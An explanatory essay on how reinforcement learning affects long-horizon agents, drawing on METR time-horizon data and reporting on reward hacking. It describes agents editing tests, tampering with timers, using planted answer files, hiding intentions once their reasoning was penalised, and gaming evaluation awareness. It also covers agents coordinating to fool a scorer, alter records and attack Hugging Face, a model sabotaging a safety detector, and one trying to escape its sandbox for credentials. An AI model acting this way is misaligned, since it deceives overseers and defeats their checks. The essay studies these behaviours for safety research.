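METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), suggests that models came to handle longer tasks mainly because they became more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with improvements in reasoning and tool use. RL plausibly taught them to adapt, since R1-Zero's traces came to include more checking and more changes of approach during training. o1-preview also solved nearly all the longer Blocksworld problems once a validator pointed out its mistakes.

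Real tasks are less uniform than this arithmetic assumes. If errors came at a constant rate, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, because log 0.8 divided by log 0.5 is 0.32. For Opus 4.6 it is about a tenth. One likely reason is that some tasks contain an obstacle the model can't overcome, while others are easy for it despite their length. GPT-5 always passes some tasks and always fails others, which fits this explanation. Making fewer slips would not help it with the tasks it always fails.

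The fitted curve may also exaggerate the difference between the 50% and 80% horizons. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which makes the curve too shallow. When METR replaced the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, but the headline 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change only improved the model's record.

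### Shorter horizons in other settings

Someone who delegates important work needs better odds than 50%. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart puts Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at about four hours for 80% success and at least 16 hours for 50%. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) says that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile. METR can't yet measure 99% horizons, which would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths.

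Horizons also vary greatly by type of work. According to the same note, they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight, partly because models had trouble perceiving what was on the screen. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of work with 108 long tasks that involve several applications, specialised software and realistic files. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a paper on software for running agents, reports that these tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours.

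The full-completion score on *OSWorld 2.0* at its launch in June 2026 was 20.6%. This score gives no credit for unfinished jobs, but a separate score averages partial progress. An agent that does nine-tenths of every job would score 0% on full completion and could score about 90% on partial progress. A low full-completion score may therefore result from bad planning, a misread screen or a small slip near the end.

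Work inside AI companies gives another check, because it wasn't designed as a test. In September, Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks at OpenAI had still needed human intervention. The company's November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents complete research tasks on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
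|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates roughly doubled or better in seven months, but they remain far below what a week-long horizon would suggest. They also vary with the work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggle to plan experiments, and that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. In terms of the arithmetic above, such an agent repairs too few of its errors because it doesn't detect them.

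Naam uses these company figures to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what agents can do. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He compares both figures with horizons extrapolated from a general index of AI ability, which are 41 and 33 times longer.

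Only part of the gap comes from how the two sides measure time. METR times people who are new to a project, whereas OpenAI's researchers already know their own code, so a job that takes one of them an hour might take METR's contractors much longer. Naam acknowledges this and puts the estimated difference at up to tenfold. Even a tenfold correction would leave benchmark horizons three to four times as long as those at the companies, though the size of the remaining gap is uncertain because his benchmark figures are extrapolations.

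### How long-running agents fail

An agent may fail because it chose a bad plan or because it lost track of where it was in a good one. Two studies suggest that losing track is common.

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 68 data-analysis tasks built from real Kaggle notebooks, with about 33 turns per task and 2,225 in total. The agent has to update its analysis, try hypothetical changes, return to earlier versions and combine results from several versions. For example, an analyst might remove incomplete records, ask what would happen if prices rose by 10%, and then go back to the original prices. The agent has to undo the price change while still leaving out the incomplete records.

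The best of five leading models averaged 48.45% accuracy. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points from early to late turns, and errors in handling long dependencies accounted for 52% to 69% of failures. Forgetting may not explain the whole fall, because late questions may be harder if they combine more earlier work. Since the questions tell the agent what to do next, the test measures its ability to maintain an analysis more than its ability to plan one.

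*AgentLongBench* (2026) also found that accuracy fell sharply as episodes grew longer and involved more tool use, including for agents with added memory systems. Text length was only part of the cause, since models did worse at the same total length when the answer was buried in dense tool output. They often relied on remembered knowledge when the wording contained clues, but struggled to follow a changing state over many steps. This resembles the earlier finding that disguising names lowered many models' scores on planning problems.

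Neither result shows how often agents abandon a plan deliberately and how often they forget it. A researcher could find out by showing failing agents their original plan again. An agent that recovers had forgotten the plan, while one that carries on as before either rejected it or couldn't follow it.

The effect of RL is also hard to isolate, because METR's series and *LongDS-Bench* compare finished models that differ in many ways. The clearest before-and-after evidence comes from the experiments described earlier, on much shorter tasks. RL made the small model in the household tasks get stuck in loops far less, though even a coin-flip reward had this effect. RL also got Mirtaheri and colleagues' agent to resume checks it had begun to skip. On long tasks, less looping would save steps and more checking would catch errors, but neither change requires better foresight.

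### What a long horizon owes to planning

METR looks for tasks that can't be split into independent pieces. It would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. Success at such tasks shows that an agent can keep working toward a goal through many connected steps, something BabyAGI's users rarely saw. It is also evidence against the idea that a model's errors must accumulate until it fails.

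But a long task for a person may be a short one for a model. METR notes that agents often write code in one go and need to look up less information. Suppose a programmer spends five hours learning a software library and one hour using it. A model that learned the library in pretraining only has to do the last hour's work, yet METR counts it as completing a six-hour task. Some of the growth in time horizons could therefore come from models knowing more rather than planning better.

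The harness can also affect results. When METR ran the same tasks on new evaluation software, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, both within the margins of error. The tools a harness provides could matter more. *LongHorizon-Harness* lets agents type commands in *OSWorld 2.0*, while the main official baselines typically use only the graphical interface. One command can replace dozens of clicks, which shortens the task without improving the model's planning.

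Agents also benefit from being able to try repeatedly within one attempt, where they can often make a change, test it and try again. METR averages its results over separate attempts, so its horizons don't benefit from luck in the way that pass@k does. The large drop in Opus 4.6's horizon without the public tasks came almost entirely from a few tasks that allow this kind of retrying, in which the agent optimises a piece of machine-learning code. On one of them, Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Opus 4.6 may simply be good at optimisation, where persistence and careful measurement help but which can require little foresight.

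Any task that a program can score can also be used for RL training. METR warns that developers train models heavily on such tasks, which makes it hard to build an automatically scored test that doesn't overstate performance in real work. The LessWrong post *how to game the metr plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original collection took between one and four hours, the range that contained the horizons of the leading models of 2025. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could have lengthened its model's horizon by training on similar problems, even by accident.

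METR has started to include work that is harder to score automatically. One of the five tasks in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 tested reasoning about conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). In the November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers judged. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are what we would expect if RL mainly improves work that a program can check, but the tasks could also be harder for other reasons, and METR's comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

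## Does training on rewards produce strategies nobody asked for?

METR's two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol showed that cheating can make a model's time horizon look more than 20 times longer. A model that cheats this much has found ways to score that the test's designers did not intend. Bengio expects such behaviour from a system that RL has taught to seek goals.

### Why a reward for results can favour cheating

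Exame's *Quando a IA trapaceia* (2026) gives an example in which a company asks a coding agent to repair a program and checks the repair with automatic tests. The agent earns the same reward whether it fixes the fault or edits the tests so that the faulty program passes. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high reward through a solution its developers did not intend. NIST, the American standards agency, treats it as a known problem of RL.

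Suppose that early in training the agent tries an honest repair 90% of the time and edits the tests 10% of the time. Honest repairs pass in 20% of cases and edits in 95%. The average reward is

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.275

Honest attempts score 0.075 below this average and edits score 0.675 above it. The policy gradient therefore moves the model towards editing, even though about two-thirds of its successes so far came from honest attempts.

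A checker can catch some of the edits and give them no reward. If it catches a share d, edits succeed 0.95 × (1 − d) of the time. They keep their advantage until that figure falls to the success rate of honest work:

| Honest attempts that succeed | Edits the checker must catch to remove the advantage |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 20% | 79% |
| 0% (an impossible task) | 100% |

Training encourages cheating most on hard tasks, and on an impossible task only cheating can earn a reward. When a checker catches some cheating edits but misses others, only the missed ones earn rewards, so training favours edits that are hard to spot.

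An agent can learn such strategies without language or foresight. Exame also describes an example from Google DeepMind in which an agent was supposed to stack one block on another. Its reward depended on the height of one part of the block it was meant to stack, so it learned to turn that block over instead. It found this trick by trial and error, with no human stories about cheating to imitate.

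The argument about unwanted strategies goes further. Bengio's version from September 2026 has roughly these steps:

1. RL makes behaviour that earned a reward more likely, whatever means the model used.
2. The reward only approximates what developers want. Human raters, for example, may reward flattery or miss a deception.
3. A larger model with longer training searches better for actions that achieve its goals, so it also gets better at finding actions that exploit this gap.
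4. Staying in operation, learning about the world and gaining control over it help with almost any goal. A capable system may therefore pursue these "instrumental goals" although nobody gave them to it.

The arithmetic above supports the claims about rewards, but the claim about instrumental goals needs more support. In an ordinary programming exercise nobody tries to switch the agent off, so resisting shutdown earns no reward. To resist shutdown, the model would have to learn a general habit of working out what helps it reach a goal, then apply that habit in situations that training never included. RL also can't reinforce a strategy until the model first tries it, either because of pretraining or by chance.

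When Bengio launched his non-profit LawZero in June 2025, he cited growing evidence of deception, cheating and self-preservation in leading models (Fortune, 2025). In his 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, he blamed RL for reward hacking and instrumental goals, but attributed human-like drives to imitation.

The forum post *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, written about three months after OpenAI announced o1, argues that a pure language model has no reason to lie strategically, because its training doesn't teach it to plan ahead. It says that once RL becomes central to training, strategic behaviour earns rewards, and developers can no longer trust a reasoning trace, because the reward depends only on the result. The post partly overstates the difference, since base models already choose some words to suit what comes later. It is also wrong that RL explicitly trains models to plan ahead,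 since RL rewards results however the model reaches them. But later experiments partly support its prediction about reasoning traces.

### How often do current models cheat?

In April 2025 METR found reward hacking in about 1% to 2% of its test runs with OpenAI's o3, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. In one case o3 had to write a fast program and instead tampered with the clock that timed it.

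Three newer tests compare many models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests 13 models on multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a check. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* describes CheatBench, a Center for AI Safety test that hides a file with the finished answer in every task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, based on TechCrunch's reporting, gives results from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026.

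| Test | Lowest rate of cheating | Highest rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Hacking Benchmark (May 2026) | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 13.9% (a model from the DeepSeek-R1 family) |
| CheatBench (September 2026) | 48.2% (OpenAI's Astra) | 81.5% (Grok 4.6) |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker (December 2026) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

In the 25-scenario Gray Swan test, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time, and Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time.

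OpenAI's Astra models had the lowest rate in both of the later tests, but one rate is 60 times the other. The tests were different and covered different versions of Astra. CheatBench did not forbid models to use the answer file, so some of its "cheating" may be no worse than using a document that a colleague left on a shared drive. The rate also varies with the type of task. Claude Fable 5.1 used the planted answers in 5% of game tasks and in all tasks involving complex reports or factual knowledge.

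In one CheatBench case that is harder to excuse, a Claude Opus model failed seven times to design a protein, then found a file with another agent's results. It wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy the file, but opened it a second later.

Cheating seems to be common on long tasks. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, which summarises a METR report, says that agents cheated in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that take a person at least eight hours. It also says that about 25 of 44 misalignment incidents involved deception, and that in five of these the agent's actions could have fooled users even on closer inspection.

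All these figures depend on detecting cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect it in programming tasks: extra tests that the agent never sees, a language model that judges the work, and a program that detects edits to the test files. The language model was very good at detecting clear cases, and the extra tests added little.

These comparisons don't include the same models before RL, so they can't show how much RL contributes to cheating. They do suggest that RL doesn't always lead to frequent cheating, since leading models that have all had plenty of it cheat at rates from under 1% to over 60% on the same test.

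### Recognising a test

A low cheating rate may mean that a model has learned not to cheat, or that it recognises tests and behaves better in them. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

Tests can badly underestimate how often a model cheats if it cheats less when it recognises a test. Suppose a model cheats 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises a fifth of tests, its measured rate is 8.2%. If its successor has the same two cheating rates but recognises four-fifths of tests, the measured rate falls to 2.8%, even though it cheats just as often in ordinary work.

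RL may make models more aware that they are being tested. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that a model's mentions of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% during an RL run meant to improve its abilities, not its safety. Unlike the tests of cheating, this result compares a model before and after RL, but it covers only one run of one model. The model may also recognise a test without saying so or mention one out of habit, and a longer reasoning trace gives it more chances to bring up the subject.

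The trend appears to have continued. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning in some tests, and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the 0.8% rate in Gray Swan's test, so that rate may be a weaker guide to its ordinary work than it seems.

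Noticing a test is strategic only if the model then behaves differently because of what the testers will see. Models that notice a test don't always behave better.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. The agents used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some found a way to communicate. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared message board in less than a week, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

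Cotra and another METR researcher, with a colleague from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. They reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given a task that an unnoticed fault in the benchmark made impossible. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the required answers without doing the tasks. But they wrote in their reasoning that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject improperly obtained answers. They then spent days on projects to fool the scorer or alter the records. METR thinks the attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects and seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal an answer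 key.

The agents divided the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and other agents passed on parts of their assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through others. Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gain information for the group. They also warned newcomers not to look at the improper answers, because they expected that anyone who had seen them would be disqualified. METR says that together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

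This is much stronger evidence of strategy than the unbelieved promises in the dining game. The most telling detail is that the agents were trying to evade a check that OpenAI had never set up. They had inferred it from a paper about the benchmark, and they could have succeeded by submitting the answers they had. So the scorer's responses can't have led them to these projects by trial and error. They were acting as a planner does, on a prediction of what the scorer would do, even though the prediction was false.

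The investigation relied heavily on AI agents, which METR calls often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Some messages were missing, and OpenAI could remove non-public information, although METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the board, and at least one that found the plan judged it malicious and refused to join.

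Two weeks after the report appeared, Bengio (2026) called recent cybersecurity incidents "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI" in a TIME essay, *AI Is at a Turning Point*. In his post two days later, he argued that reward-seeking agents will collaborate whenever their goals overlap. The goals of the agents with impossible tasks did overlap, since a general way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. But the incident alone can't show that RL taught them to cooperate. METR did not examine earlier incidents from training, which might have shown where the behaviour began.

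### Bad specifications, borrowed stories or learned reasoning

The simplest explanation is that people set the task badly, but that explains only part of the incident. Exame stresses that the term "reward hacking" implies no human-like intention to cheat, only a poorly specified task or a loophole in the scoring. Impossible tasks did set off the incident, which fits this explanation. However, METR found agents that joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks.

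Another possibility, as in the blackmail case, is that the agents were acting out stories from their training text. One agent reacted to the discovery of the board with "OH MY GOD!", and a network that continues text in the style of a thriller might well recruit accomplices. This explains the tone better than the content, since no story could have supplied the technical details of the benchmark's scorer. But the agents could have learned the general idea of forming a conspiracy in pretraining and used their skills to work out the details.

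The explanation closest to the strong claim is that RL taught the models to reason from ends to means, and that they used this ability on the scorer as they would on any other obstacle. Each explanation predicts different results if researchers change the conditions:

| Experiment | Badly specified task | Imitation of stories | Means-end reasoning from RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the limits clearly and let agents report that a task is impossible | Most cheating stops | Cheating continues where the setting resembles a familiar story | Cheating continues where it still pays |
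| Test one model before, during and after RL | Little change, once differences in skill are taken into account | Cheating is present before RL | Cheating grows during RL |
| Tell agents truthfully that altering the records can't affect the score | They stop altering them | They often carry on | They stop altering them |

The rows could answer the question together, but no single row does. METR wants investigators of future incidents to ask similar questions. According to The Decoder, these include whether particular RL runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether an agent would have gone further under other circumstances. Outsiders can't answer them without access to earlier versions of the model and its training records.

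An Anthropic experiment, described in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, comes closer to isolating the cause. Researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to exploit rewards, then trained it by RL in real programming environments. It learned to cheat, and it also began to deceive people about its aims. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misbehaviour. Nobody had trained it in deception or sabotage, and both increased when it learned to cheat.

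RL can therefore spread bad conduct well beyond the behaviour it rewards. But the model was given the tricks in hints, so the experiment doesn't show that RL would have discovered them unaided. The wider misbehaviour also depended on the prompts used in training. It fell dramatically when they said that exploiting the reward was allowed, and increased when they strictly forbade it.

If RL had only taught the model that deception leads to reward, this change of wording should have made little difference. Anthropic theorises that a model with permission to cheat no longer links cheating to other harmful behaviour. That link probably comes from human writing, in which people who break one rule often break others. On this view, the reward strengthens an action, and pretraining influences what kind of character the action suggests. Imitation and RL would then work together, as Bengio also believes.

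In August 2026, Anthropic trained another model in environments with known loopholes. According to Exame, the model also learned to exploit them, and in simulated cybersecurity tests tried to leave its isolated area and obtain credentials. The researchers built both experiments to provoke this behaviour, so neither shows how common it is in ordinary use.

### Training against cheating

The largest reported reduction comes from OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), its work with Apollo. The researchers measured covert actions, meaning that a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They then trained models to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting:

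| Model | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

This is roughly a 30-fold reduction, but rare, serious failures remained. OpenAI also warns that greater awareness of being tested may have affected the results. A model that has learned to think about rules against scheming could easily become better at recognising tests for scheming.

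Punishing bad intentions in the reasoning trace is riskier. In March 2025 OpenAI reported on an unreleased reasoning model that often wrote openly that it was going to cheat. Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating* describes how, when training penalised such statements, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. The checker was again imperfect, because it penalised what the model wrote and so favoured cheating without writing about it. The result also supports the forum post's warning about traces.

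Ordinary RLHF only partly worked in Anthropic's experiment. The model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when programming, so someone who tested it only in chat would have missed the problem. Anthropic has since adopted the permissive prompts. They don't aim to stop the cheating itself, but they limit how much it leads to other bad behaviour, which is useful because developers can't close every loophole.

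Researchers at Scale AI also accept the cheating and try to make it visible. *Beyond the Black Box*, by Siegel and Turpin, describes prompts that reveal which wrong answer will earn a reward, for example by saying that a Stanford professor believes it. Models with standard training learned to give that answer and usually invented reasons for it. The Scale team fine-tuned other models to acknowledge when such hints influenced them, then trained them with RL. These models still followed the hints, but almost always admitted it. A monitor can then catch the false answers, provided that models also admit to following hints in less artificial situations.

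Bengio would change the objective of training. His proposed Scientist AI would learn to estimate whether statements are true, instead of imitating people or pleasing them. Developers could use it to judge whether another agent's next action is likely to cause harm, and later build agents from it. He told Wiblin that he had mathematical guarantees for the approach that hold under certain conditions, but had not yet published them. LawZero planned to train small models this way and compare them with ordinary models of the same size.
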